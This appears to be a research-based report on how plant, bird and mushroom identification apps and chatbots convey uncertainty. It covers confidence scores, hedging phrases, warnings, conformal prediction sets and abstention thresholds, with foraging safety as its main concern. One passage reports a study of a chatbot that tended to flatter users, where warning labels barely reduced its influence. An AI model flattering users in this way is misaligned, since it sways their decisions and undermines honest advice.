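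The case for blaming AI is stronger here than for the mushroom poisonings, because the surge has a clear starting date, it appeared in several cities at once, and callers themselves blame AI. But their accounts are testimony rather than a count, and some of them would have called anyway. A few of the frightened callers may have had a real emergency that they would otherwise have slept through.

When a chatbot or search summary sends everyone to a poison centre, people rarely notice its mistakes. But most exposures are harmless, so the few people who need help end up in a long queue with many who didn't need to call. The questions were mostly general ones about food and did not involve a species app.

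The extra calls could also distort the mushroom figures, because ANSES counts people with symptoms who come to the centres' attention. If people with a mild stomach ache after an omelette now ring because an AI answer suggested it, recorded poisonings go up even if no more people have fallen ill. Calls to the Bordeaux centre, the source of the 211 cases, had already risen by half over the summer. Nobody has worked out how much this matters, but it should affect counts of severe cases less, since people with failing livers end up in hospital with or without a chatbot's advice.

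### Why official advice differs

ANSES tells people not to eat a mushroom identified with a phone app, because the risk of error is high. Chinese authorities go further and tell people to leave wild mushrooms alone. Several local disease-control offices warned in the summer of 2026 against using AI tools to judge them, according to 新浪网's *食品安全丨被AI识图误导，食用有毒菌后进ICU* (2026), and food safety officials in Sichuan said that even local people can misjudge them. 東京都西多摩保健所's *毒きのこによる食中毒に注意！* (2024), from a Tokyo public health office, also cautions about field guides, since Japan has more than 6,000 species of mushroom and a guide covers 1,000 at most.

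American advice is a little more relaxed about the apps. A physician at the Cleveland Clinic says an app isn't enough to tell an edible mushroom from a poisonous one. Rick Van de Poll, a mushroom instructor in New Hampshire, told Christensen the apps are helpful but people shouldn't use them to decide what to eat.

Poison Control's recommendation of PictureThis is compatible with ANSES's advice because it is for people who want to identify a plant that someone has already touched or swallowed. ANSES advises people who haven't yet eaten their mushrooms and can avoid all risk by throwing them away. A parent whose child has chewed a leaf no longer has that choice, and a probable name may be better than none.

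Plants are also safer to misidentify than mushrooms. Torrents, Reynoard and colleagues (2024), in *Food Confusion Between Edible and Poisonous Plants*, reviewed 2,197 cases handled by the Marseille poison centre between 2002 and 2023 in which people had mistaken a poisonous plant for food. The plant most often involved was oleander, whose leaves resemble bay leaves. Among people with symptoms, about 0.9% had severe poisoning and one person died. In the French mushroom figures for 2022, about 1.9% of cases were severe. Many of the plant mistakes happened before plant apps existed, and the study doesn't record whether anyone used one.

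The Poison Control page's caveats don't cover one risk. The page directs people to enter the plant's botanical name in an online tool that recommends what to do, so anyone who copies a wrong name from the app will get advice for the wrong plant. For emergencies, the page also refers people to a Facebook group of volunteer experts, who want several clear pictures with a coin or ruler for scale. The volunteers don't give medical advice and aren't part of Poison Control.

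French poison centres have had a similar arrangement since 2014 with a network of mycologists called Mycoliste, who identified the mushrooms from the 2022 meals. The mycologists work mostly from photographs, so ANSES wants foragers to photograph their mushrooms before cooking them, though it doesn't want them to use an app to identify them.

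## Do percentages, words or warnings help users judge when to trust an app?

People usually follow an AI system more when it shows a high confidence score than a low one, but most experiments have not found that they make better decisions as a result. Words such as "likely" have similar effects and mean different things to different readers. A warning on every answer can't help users tell good answers from bad ones. Most of this evidence comes from tasks other than naming species, but the Berlin bee experiment also gave no sign that seeing a score protects people from wrong answers.

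### Percentages

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, paid 72 people to guess from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant guessed first, then chose between their own guess and a computer model's. Half of them also saw the model's confidence in each case, which was well calibrated. Participants earned five cents for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one.

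When the model's confidence was above 80%, people who could see it chose the model's answer significantly more often than people who couldn't. Below 60%, they seemed to choose it less often. People who couldn't see the confidence relied on the model about equally at every level. Showing the confidence therefore changed people's reliance as the designers wanted, but it didn't make their final answers more accurate.

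Zhang and colleagues think this is because the same cases were hard for both people and the model. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model 75%. When the model's confidence was high, most people already agreed with it, so extra trust changed few answers. When its confidence was low, their own guesses were no better. Similarly, a low score may give a beginner good reason to doubt an app's name for a small brown mushroom, but it doesn't provide a better one.

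The experiment may still underestimate how much a score helps people outdoors. Participants had to pick one of two guesses, whereas a walker can take another photograph, ask somebody or leave the mushroom where it is. A low score that prompts any of these is useful, even if the walker never learns the species.

A much larger experiment, from June 2025, suggests that confidence displays make only a small difference to first impressions. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one right or wrong chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. The wrong plant advice was to water it every day and keep it in direct sun. The answer came with a high or low confidence label, a confidence percentage of 85% or 30%, sources, or nothing extra.

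On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated answers shown with high confidence 3.77 on average and those shown with low confidence 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same amount. People therefore still considered low-confidence answers more accurate than not, and percentages worked no better than labels in this respect. People trusted answers with a percentage slightly less than those with a label, but that doesn't show which format led them to trust the right answers.

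After the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the type of display no longer affected trust. Trust fell further if the chatbot had shown high confidence, so Warren and colleagues suggest erring towards cautious scores. But most users of a plant app never learn whether its answer was correct, so their first impression may last.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. The paper also cites research in medicine where confidence scores did improve diagnosis. The medical result fits Zhang's explanation, because people with medical training can fall back on their own knowledge when the score is low.

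The other paper, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), tested more detailed displays of uncertainty in chatbot answers. Marking the uncertainty of individual fragments of text made people agree with the AI more. Marking it for each relation stated in the answer made them click fewer links and do fewer web searches, although they didn't agree with the AI more often. A display meant to encourage checking can evidently reduce it. A forager who sees 70% might likewise feel that the app has already dealt with the doubt, and not dig up the stem to check.

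### When the displayed confidence is wrong

All this assumes that the score is accurate, but scores in species apps often aren't. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of modestly inaccurate scores. They asked 126 people to decide whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with advice from a program that was right 70% of the time. The program's average confidence score was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

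The program's advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence score was accurate, 7.2 points when the score was inflated, and 6.5 points when it was too low. A ten-point error in the score removed roughly two-fifths of the benefit. People who saw inflated scores accepted more wrong advice, and people who saw scores that were too low rejected more right advice.

Only 26% of the people with an overconfident program recognized it as overconfident, and 29% of those with an underconfident program recognized it as underconfident. They had all practiced on ten photographs with their program, but nobody told them which answers were right. Most people who use a mushroom app aren't told either.

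In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether their program was overconfident, underconfident or accurate, and gave them feedback during the practice round. About three-quarters then recognized the problem. Those with the overconfident program accepted fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, and their final accuracy didn't significantly improve. Their trust in the program's answers fell along with their trust in its scores, although the program was still right 70% of the time. Warning users that an app's percentages run a little high might therefore make them trust its identifications less than they should.

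People can learn to correct a misleading score if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was most common in a short animation. The dots were evenly split, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue. After each of 50 judgements, participants learned whether they had been correct.

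People using an overconfident AI judged correctly 55% of the time over the first ten rounds and 87% over the last ten, about as well as people whose AI gave accurate scores. They had learned that a score of 60% or 70% was a bad sign. In another group, the AI was more likely to be wrong when its score was higher, and 44% of people never learned to use the scores.

This is encouraging for a birder who often goes and finds the bird that Merlin has named. But learning was easier in the experiment than it is outdoors, because feedback came every time, the scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones, and the same correction worked throughout. A BirdNET user would need different corrections for wrens and swallows, and no correction would help with a photograph of a mushroom species that isn't on the app's list.

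Without such lessons, people judge a system by what they have seen of its record. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes research finding that stated confidence influences whether people believe an answer, but observed accuracy has a stronger effect on whether they accept it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a similar earlier result, in which the level of confidence barely affected trust and the model's stated and actual accuracy mattered more. Species apps often seem more accurate than they are, because users notice so few of their mistakes.

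### Words

Many apps use phrases instead of percentages, and the best-known research on how people read such phrases concerns climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines its terms numerically. "Likely" means a chance of more than 66%, and "very likely" more than 90%. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked American volunteers what the terms meant in sentences from the panel's reports. The volunteers' answers varied widely but tended towards the middle of the scale, with "very likely" well below 90% and "very unlikely" well above 10%.

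Budescu's team found that a separate table of definitions did little to help readers. Readers' interpretations came closer to the official meaning when the sentence itself included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The team later found the same advantage in samples from 24 countries. An app that explains "pretty sure" on a help page is using the less effective method.

Small changes in wording can make a big difference to how often people rely on an AI's answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports these rates for different phrases placed before the answer.

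| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

Every figure is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences could be chance. Still, readers apparently interpret "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differently, though a developer could easily treat them as equivalent. iNaturalist's older interface uses "pretty sure", which only about half of these people considered good enough to act on. BirdNET's "almost certain" would presumably rank near the top.

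The most careful experiment on chatbots is reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). Its 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group had no AI, while the other three saw answers adapted from a real AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For one of these three groups, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another saw impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but it seems", and the third saw no hedges.

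| What people saw | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| Half the answers hedged with "I'm not sure" | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| Half the answers hedged impersonally | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| No AI | 74% | 78% | 65% |

The first-person hedge made people significantly more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. The impersonal hedge produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance. People still relied too much on the AI when it hedged, since those without it did much better on the questions it got wrong. About 93% of people without the AI searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw its unhedged answers.

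The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. The improvement must therefore have come from general caution, which helps when half the answers are wrong. The figures in *I’m Not Sure, But…* for hedged and unhedged answers allow a rough estimate for a better system. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people reacted as they did in the experiment, they would answer correctly 82% of the time after an unhedged answer and 76% after an impersonal hedge. "I'm not sure" would lower their accuracy by only about one point. Random hedging helps users of a poor system, but a good system needs to hedge mostly when it is wrong.

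This may explain why other research has had different results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a finding that hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate. People who saw "I'm not sure" were also less inclined to use the system again, and one complained that it was "very non-committal in its answers".

Most participants understood that the hedge was meant to show the AI had trouble with that question. A few thought it was there to avoid liability or to make the AI seem more human. A forager who thinks an app's maker hedges to avoid liability has little reason to check the stem because of a hedge.

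### "7 out of 10 answers like this were right"

A frequency gives the same information as a percentage but makes clear what is being counted. "7 out of 10 answers like this were right" is harder to misread as meaning that the mushroom looks 70% like the species named, or that 70% of people agree.

Research on communicating risk mostly favours showing frequencies. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) cites studies in which frequency displays worked well, especially for people who are less comfortable with numbers. One common version is the icon array, a grid of, for example, 100 small symbols with 70 coloured in. Format also affects how serious a risk seems. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" as less risky than "10 in 200", though all three are the same risk.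 The paper therefore advises against comparing risks with different denominators and suggests giving more than one format.

*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), however, reports that Joslyn and Nichols found people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency. In related experiments, the format mattered much less than whether the forecast matched the decision. People who had to decide whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots made few errors when they were given the probability of winds above that speed. By that reasoning, someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom would want to know the chance that it is poisonous, which an app can't reliably estimate from its scores.

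Nobody appears to have tested a frequency display in a plant, bird or mushroom app. In the closest experiment, reported in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 people without medical training to decide from photographs whether 15 skin marks were harmless moles or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Participants decided once alone and again after seeing a classifier's answer, which was right for 12 of the 15. One group got no confidence information, one got the raw percentage, one got a calibrated percentage and one got a frequency.

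When people disagreed with the classifier, only the group shown frequencies became more likely to change their minds as its confidence rose. In both groups shown percentages, the score had no detectable effect on whether people switched, even after calibration. This is the best evidence that frequencies can influence people when percentages don't, but it comes from only about a dozen people per group, mostly young and well educated.

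The wording was also clumsy. For a calibrated confidence of 72%, participants read that the AI would label 72 of 100 similar samples benign, and that 51 of those 72 would be benign. A reader could easily conclude that the answer had a 51% chance of being right. "Of 100 answers like this, 72 were right" would be shorter and clearer, though it might have worked better or worse than the original wording.

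Even the frequency group did not follow the classifier's wrong answers less often. When the classifier was wrong and a participant had been right, the participant switched to the classifier's answer in 12 of 21 cases with the frequency display and in 8 of 18 with no confidence information, a difference that could be chance. One of the classifier's three errors was a melanoma that it labelled harmless with a raw confidence of 94%, a figure that is misleading however clearly it is stated.

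The classifier's advice reduced the less dangerous kind of mistake. Across all four groups, the number of harmless moles that people took for cancer fell from 321 to 215, while the number of melanomas they took for harmless went from 32 to 34. If a mushroom app had the same effect, people would throw away fewer edible mushrooms but eat about as many poisonous ones.

### Warnings

A warning that appears with every answer contains no information about any particular answer. Let w be the share of an app's answers that are wrong, a the chance that a wrong answer carries the warning, and b the chance that a right one does. Then

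share of warned answers that are wrong = a × w / [a × w + b × (1 − w)]

If the warning always appears, a and b are both 1, and the share is w. For an app that is wrong 20 times in 100, the table compares a constant warning with one that appears on 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones.

| | Answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant warning | 100 | 20 | 20% |
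| Selective warning, answers that carry it | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Selective warning, answers without it | 80 | 8 | 10% |

The selective warning is very informative, but answers without it may look as if somebody has checked them. In a 2020 study of news headlines, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false stories carried a warning, people judged the unmarked false ones slightly more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The eight unmarked wrong answers in the table could therefore do more harm after the change than before it.

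People also stop noticing warnings that never change. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues at Brigham Young University scanned people's brains while they repeatedly viewed computer security warnings, and reported in 2015 that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply after the second viewing. In a later three-week field experiment, the same group found that people heeded permission warnings on their phones less and less, though the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance. Neither experiment involved an identification app, but someone who scans twenty mushrooms on a walk sees the same warning twenty times.

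*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a fixed sentence reminding users to verify a chatbot's advice. The researchers acknowledge that the effect may not last, and suggest varying the disclaimer or showing it only when errors are especially likely.

A warning can also fail when people do notice it. According to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people have to notice a warning, understand it and then act on it. They may discount it if the rest of the message seems useful or authoritative. A line such as "this may be inaccurate" may even increase their trust because it seems honest.

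*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some saw a banner above the whole conversation. One version disclosed only that this was an AI, a second also disclosed the flattery, and a third also explained how the flattery could affect them. The plain AI notice made no measurable difference. The other two made people think the chatbot was less objective, but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed them. Flattery is a different problem from a misidentified species, but the plain notice resembles the small print in many apps.

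#### The case for a constant "do not eat"

The warning "Do not eat a mushroom on the strength of this app" tells people what to do rather than helping them judge a name, and it can be the right advice for every photograph. Eating a wild mushroom makes sense only if the pleasure of the meal outweighs the chance of poisoning multiplied by the harm. In the earlier illustration, one in 70 mushrooms that the app identified as edible species was poisonous. Few people would accept that risk for a plate of mushrooms, and many would refuse one in 1,000. No photograph can make the risk low enough, because it can't record the smell or the spore print, so the advice doesn't need to vary with the app's score.

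That argument shows that the advice is correct, but it doesn't show that people follow it. The Doubao user in China and one Picture Mushroom reviewer both ate mushrooms despite warnings. These cases can't show how many people the warnings have stopped, because people who were stopped have nothing to report. A constant warning, or the chatbots' near-universal caveats in Quesma's mushroom test, could be preventing many poisonings or very few.

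A warning against eating something based on the app's identification probably works better if the app doesn't contradict it, for example with a green "edible" label beside the name. Limiting the warning to fungi and wild plants that people gather as food would also help, because people who see it under every garden plant get used to ignoring it.

### What the design guidelines recommend

In *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, Zhao and Xu (2025) recommend that systems tell users when a prediction is uncertain or rests on incomplete data. They also review the guidelines on this problem that Microsoft, Google and Apple have published for developers.

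Apple's Human Interface Guidelines tell developers to find out what their confidence values mean before displaying them, and in general to translate them into concepts people already understand. They allow numbers where people expect statistics, as in weather forecasts or sports. Where possible, they recommend suggesting an action, such as advising a traveller to buy a ticket now or wait for a better price.

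Turning a confidence score into a recommendation is sensible for air fares, where a mistake costs money. A mushroom app that did this too literally would turn a score of 95% into "good to eat", which would be dangerous. It would be safer to suggest the next check, such as "photograph the base of the stem". Apple's first piece of advice, to know what the scores mean, is the hardest to follow, because developers can't know this without testing the scores on photographs like the users' own.

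Microsoft recommends hedging phrases, including "I am 60% confident that…" and "I'm not sure, but it seems…", and cites the experiment by Kim and colleagues. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their actual users.

### One answer, reworded

The walker's greenish mushroom scored 63% for the greencracked brittlegill and 29% for the death cap after the correction for what grows in the wood. Many apps would show "Greencracked brittlegill, 63%", followed by a page about an edible species. The evidence supports something closer to this:

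> This may be a greencracked brittlegill. Out of 100 checked photos with a result like this, about 63 showed that species and about 29 showed death caps, which can kill. To help tell them apart, dig up the whole stem and photograph its base. Don't rely on this app to decide whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

The message puts the numbers in the same sentence as the words, as Budescu's results suggest, and gives them the same denominator so that users can compare them. Using 100 as the denominator also lets people read them as percentages. Mentioning the death cap makes the answer more relevant to a forager's decision, and the request for another picture gives an unsure user something to do. The last sentence would stay the same at any score, and the app would show no edibility label.

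The developer could use these figures only after checking enough real results to know that about 63 and 29 in 100 were correct. The figure for the death cap would need its own test. Without those checks, "about 63" might be just as wrong as a bare percentage while looking more trustworthy, so it would be better to leave out both numbers and keep the rest.

Each part of this wording has some support, mostly from other tasks, but nobody has tested the full wording. It is also more than ten times as long as a name and a number, and a hurried user may read only the first line. A developer could compare the two versions by giving them to different groups of walkers and counting how many in each group dig up the stem.

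## When should an app offer several names, stop at the genus, or give no answer?

An app should offer several names when a few species fit the photograph and the user can check what separates them. It should stop at the genus or family when the candidates are close relatives, and give no name when nothing on its list fits well. These answers convey uncertainty even to users who ignore or misread a percentage. Whichever answer the app gives, a photograph is not enough evidence that a wild mushroom is safe to eat.

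### Several names

Suppose someone photographs a lacy white flower head, and the app gives scores of 0.62 for wild carrot, 0.21 for cow parsley, 0.09 for poison hemlock, 0.05 for fool's parsley and 0.03 for hogweed. A prediction set is a list of candidates built to contain the true species at a stated rate. The simplest way to make one is to add names from the top until their scores reach that rate. At 90%, the set contains wild carrot, cow parsley and poison hemlock, whose scores total 0.92. At 80%, it stops at cow parsley, with a total of 0.83, and leaves out poison hemlock, the deadliest of the five.

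This rule works only if the scores are calibrated, and a species app's scores often aren't. Conformal prediction gets around the problem by checking how the classifier did on photographs that experts have already identified. The standard version, as Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) describe it in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, has four steps:

1. Set aside some identified photographs that the classifier never saw in training. Say there are 99.
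2. For each one, subtract the score of the correct species from 1. The result is close to 0 if the classifier strongly favoured the right species and close to 1 if it almost ruled it out.
3. Sort the results from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the threshold. With n photographs and a permitted error rate α, the position to take is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new photograph, list every species for which 1 minus the score is no higher than the threshold.

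If the threshold is 0.93, the app lists every species that scores at least 0.07, which again gives wild carrot, cow parsley and hemlock. If the classifier had done better on the 99 photographs and the threshold were 0.60, a species would need to score at least 0.40, and only wild carrot would qualify. At a threshold of 0.30, the minimum score would be 0.70 and the list would be empty.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the stated rate holds. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99, its result is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is badly overconfident, although a poor classifier will produce long lists.

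The guarantee depends on the new photograph resembling the calibration photographs. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new photograph in among the old ones would make no difference to the statistics. The condition fails if the calibration photographs show French plants in flower and the user is looking at a leaf in Japan, or if hemlock is much more common in the user's field than in the calibration photographs. The list also cannot include a species that the classifier never learned.

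Even when the condition holds, the 90% applies to the method over many photographs, not to the list on the screen. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe the sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Lists for blurred seedlings may contain the right name much less than 90% of the time, and lists for sunflowers nearly always.

### How an average hides a rare species

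Suppose 98% of photographs show common mushrooms and 2% show death caps. If the lists contain the right name for 91.5% of the common mushrooms but only 20% of the death caps, they contain it about 90% of the time overall, as promised.

Ding and colleagues found this pattern in a collection of Pl@ntNet photographs covering 1,081 plant species. They built 90% lists in several ways.

| How the threshold works | Average number of names | Species that the lists include half the time or less |
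|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold, after dividing each score by how common the species is | 2.57 | 180 |
| A separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |

The counts of poorly covered species are rough, because 69% of the species had fewer than ten test photographs. But the standard method clearly keeps its lists short by leaving out many rare plants.

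Separate thresholds fix that, but each species then needs enough checked photographs to calibrate its own threshold. With only eight, the formula in step 3 calls for the ninth result, which doesn't exist, so the app can keep a 90% guarantee only by putting that species on every list. A 90% guarantee for one species needs at least nine checked photographs of it, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. A developer may not have that many for a rare poisonous webcap.

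The method in the middle row divides each species' score by its share of the training photographs. If wild carrot made up 2% of the photographs and hemlock 0.1%, wild carrot's score of 0.62 would become 31 and hemlock's 0.09 would become 90, so hemlock would go on the list first. This is nearly the opposite of the base-rate correction, which favours species that are common nearby and which apps use to choose a first name. An app could use the division to decide which names to include and the correction to order them.

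Ding and colleagues also tried a weighted average of the common threshold and the separate ones. Even with 99% of the weight on the separate thresholds, the lists shrank from 780 names to 7.6. On a collection of iNaturalist photographs with 8,142 species, they shrank from 7,430 names to 55.8, still far too many for a phone screen.

Ding and colleagues gave 33 endangered plant species extra weight, up to 1,000 times that of other species. The lists of possible species then included the endangered plants more often and grew only slightly longer, with no visible loss for the other plants. A mushroom app could give deadly species extra weight in the same way, though Ding and colleagues didn't test this. Too much weight would put the death cap on every list, adding another warning that users see whatever mushroom they photograph.

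Two papers continue this work. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) aims to guarantee average coverage across species, with rare and common ones counting equally. The division method improves this average but doesn't guarantee it. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) addresses how to set thresholds for species with no calibration photographs.

### Do lists help people?

Short lists help people choose the right answer. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: recognizing an everyday object seen for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some people had no help, some saw the program's top three answers, and some saw a conformal set, which is a list whose length varies. The researchers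 matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer equally often.

People shown conformal sets were more accurate in all three tasks than people shown a fixed list of three answers. On the emotions task, for example, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 55%. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, probably because a fixed list of three doesn't show when the program is nearly certain. People also chose an answer from the set about as often as they had been told it would contain the right one. When the researchers stated a rate of 94%, for example, people chose from the set 95% of the time.

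But people with the sets did worse than people without help on some objects that the program was bad at recognizing, such as bandages and batteries. On the emotions task, the program's first answer alone was right 67% of the time, so people were often shown the right answer and chose another. Participants also saw the correct answer after every attempt, which someone using an app in the field doesn't.

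Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They asked 600 people to label 16 images each from 1,000 possible labels. They distorted 12 of the 16 with effects such as blur or frost, to imitate photographs unlike those the program had learned from. The last column of the table covers difficult distorted images whose sets averaged about 30 names.

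| What people saw | Right on all images | Right on difficult distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 41% | 24% |
| One name with its score | 63% | 17% |
| Ten names with their scores | 64% | 36% |
| A conformal set | 66% | 45% |

On the difficult distorted images, people did worse with a single name than with no help, while a long set of names helped those who could partly recognize the object. On easy distorted images, people did worst with the sets, getting 80% right compared with 90% with a single name. Length also mattered on difficult images without distortion, where people were right 74% of the time when the sets averaged eight names and 53% when they averaged about 51.

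The sets were supposed to contain the right label 95% of the time. They did so on undistorted images, but on distorted ones the rate was typically nearer 80%. A drop was to be expected, because the distorted images did not meet the exchangeability condition. On undistorted images, 90% of the people given sets chose every answer from them. That habit is risky with a species app, because the true species may not be on the list.

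Both experiments used things that most people can recognize once they see the name, but a beginner given "wild carrot, cow parsley, poison hemlock" may not know any of them. Ding and colleagues simulated this difference by comparing a perfect expert, who always picks the right name if it is on the list, with someone who picks at random. The expert does well with a list of any length that contains the right name, while the random picker gains nothing from a list of hundreds.

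A user who can't choose between the names can still look for a dangerous one. Hullman and colleagues describe a rule for cautious people, who compare the worst outcome of each action across the listed species and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Anyone who applied it to the roadside plant would leave it alone, because hemlock is on the list. But the rule ignores species that are not on the list, and a 90% list leaves out the true species up to one time in ten, so the absence of a dangerous name is a poor reason to go ahead.

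### Up the tree of life

An app can also give one name that covers several species. It adds the species' scores to get a score for their genus, and can keep adding through the family up to "plants", which scores close to 100%. iNaturalist's *new computer vision model* calls this "rolling scores up the tree". In the classifier's early years, adding was the only way to get a broader name. According to *AI training* (2018), a message from iNaturalist's co-director Scott Loarie, the model could handle only a flat list of species, without the genera and families above them.

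A threshold then determines whether the app names a species or a broader group. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a program that scores one photograph at 97.6% for water smartweed, 98.8% for its genus and 99.2% for its order. The program's documentation suggests reporting the lowest-scoring group that still reaches the threshold, which is the species at a threshold of 95% and the genus at 98%.

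The combined score of the species in a group can never fall as the group gets broader, so any app can reach any accuracy by being broad enough. Apps should therefore be judged on how much accuracy they gain for the detail they give up. In *Identification Tool Suggestions*, Loarie gave figures for 50,000 photographs in 2017. The app recommended a broader group for 77% of them and was right 93% of the time when it did. For the rest, it told users that it wasn't confident enough to recommend anything. The table shows these results per 100 photographs.

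| | Right | Wrong | No recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the first species | 57 | 43 | 0 |
| Take the recommended group | 72 | 5 | 23 |

Wrong answers fell from 43 to five, but 23 photographs got no recommendation. The answers for the other 77 lost an unknown amount of detail, since Loarie didn't report how many recommendations were a genus and how many were something as broad as "insects". The classifier has improved a great deal since then, so the gain is now smaller. In Alberta, Flora Incognita's accuracy rose only from 79% for species to 88% for genus.

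Broad names also let an app give a correct answer for some species it can't name. According to iNaturalist's *Vision Model Updates*, the team took species with too few photographs to qualify, pooled their photographs by genus or family, and trained the classifier on those groups as well. The classifier could then give at least the correct genus for a photograph of such a species.

How useful a broad name is depends on which species the group contains. For the roadside plant, no genus scores more than 0.62, because the five candidates belong to five different genera. The app would have to go up to the carrot family, which scores 1.00 and includes carrots, parsley and poison hemlock. The family name is fine for a nature diary, but the user can't tell from it whether the plant is safe. The same is true of the genus "*Amanita*", which includes both the edible grisette and the death cap, so a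 user concerned about safety would have to allow for the most dangerous species in the group.

### No answer

The remaining option is abstention, where the app gives no name if the top score falls below a cut-off. A higher cut-off prevents mistakes but also withholds correct names. The invented figures below, for 1,000 photographs, show how the number of correct names withheld for each mistake prevented changes as the cut-off rises.

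| Cut-off | Photographs with an answer | Wrong answers | Share of answers that are wrong | Right names withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 170 | 17% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 900 | 100 | 11% | 30 |
| 0.80 | 700 | 30 | 4% | 160 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 10 | 2% | 340 |

The first step is a bargain, since it removes 70 wrong answers and costs 30 right ones. The last removes only 20 wrong answers and costs 180 right ones, or nine for each mistake avoided. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a wrong name does. If a right name is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c, and the scores are calibrated, the app should answer whenever

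score > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong name does as much harm as a right one does good, the cut-off should be 0.5. Flora Incognita's cut-off of 0.2 makes sense if the harm is only a quarter of the good, which may be about right for someone curious about a flower.

The October 2026 diatom study by N'gadi and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.934, which by the same formula suits a task where the harm from a wrong name is about 14 times the benefit of a right one. The classifier named about 4,700 of the 7,090 test images and left about 2,400 to a human specialist, which raised macro-F1 from 90% to 99%, as described earlier. Choosing the cut-off by macro-F1 made it higher, because one mistake on a species with three test images lowers macro-F1 as much as dozens of mistakes on a common species.

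They also report an average error rate of 0.61% over all possible cut-offs, from answering almost nothing to answering everything, compared with 5% when the classifier answered everything. If the scores had been unrelated to whether answers were right, the two figures would have been the same, so most of the mistakes must have had low scores.

The rare diatoms that never reached the cut-off all went to the specialist, which works in a laboratory, but a walker usually has no specialist to ask. An app that never answers for rare species doesn't help someone who finds one. Abstention also works only if wrong names get low scores, and a clear photograph of a species missing from the app's list often doesn't get a low score.

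### Is it worth eating?

The same arithmetic applies to a meal. Let a meal of wild mushrooms be worth 1, let a poisoning cost H, and let p be the chance that the mushrooms are safe. Throwing them away is worth 0. Eating them is worth p − (1 − p) × H on average, which is above 0 only when

p > H / (1 + H)

| Cost of a poisoning, in meals | Chance of safety needed | Poisonous meals that a person could accept |
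|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,001 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,001 |

An H of 10 might suit a bad night with an upset stomach. An H of 10,000 is not exaggerated for liver failure, since 10,000 meals is one a day for 27 years. In the earlier illustration with chatbots, about one in 70 mushrooms given an edible name was poisonous, so eating them is worthwhile only for someone who thinks a poisoning is less than about 70 times as bad as the meal is good.

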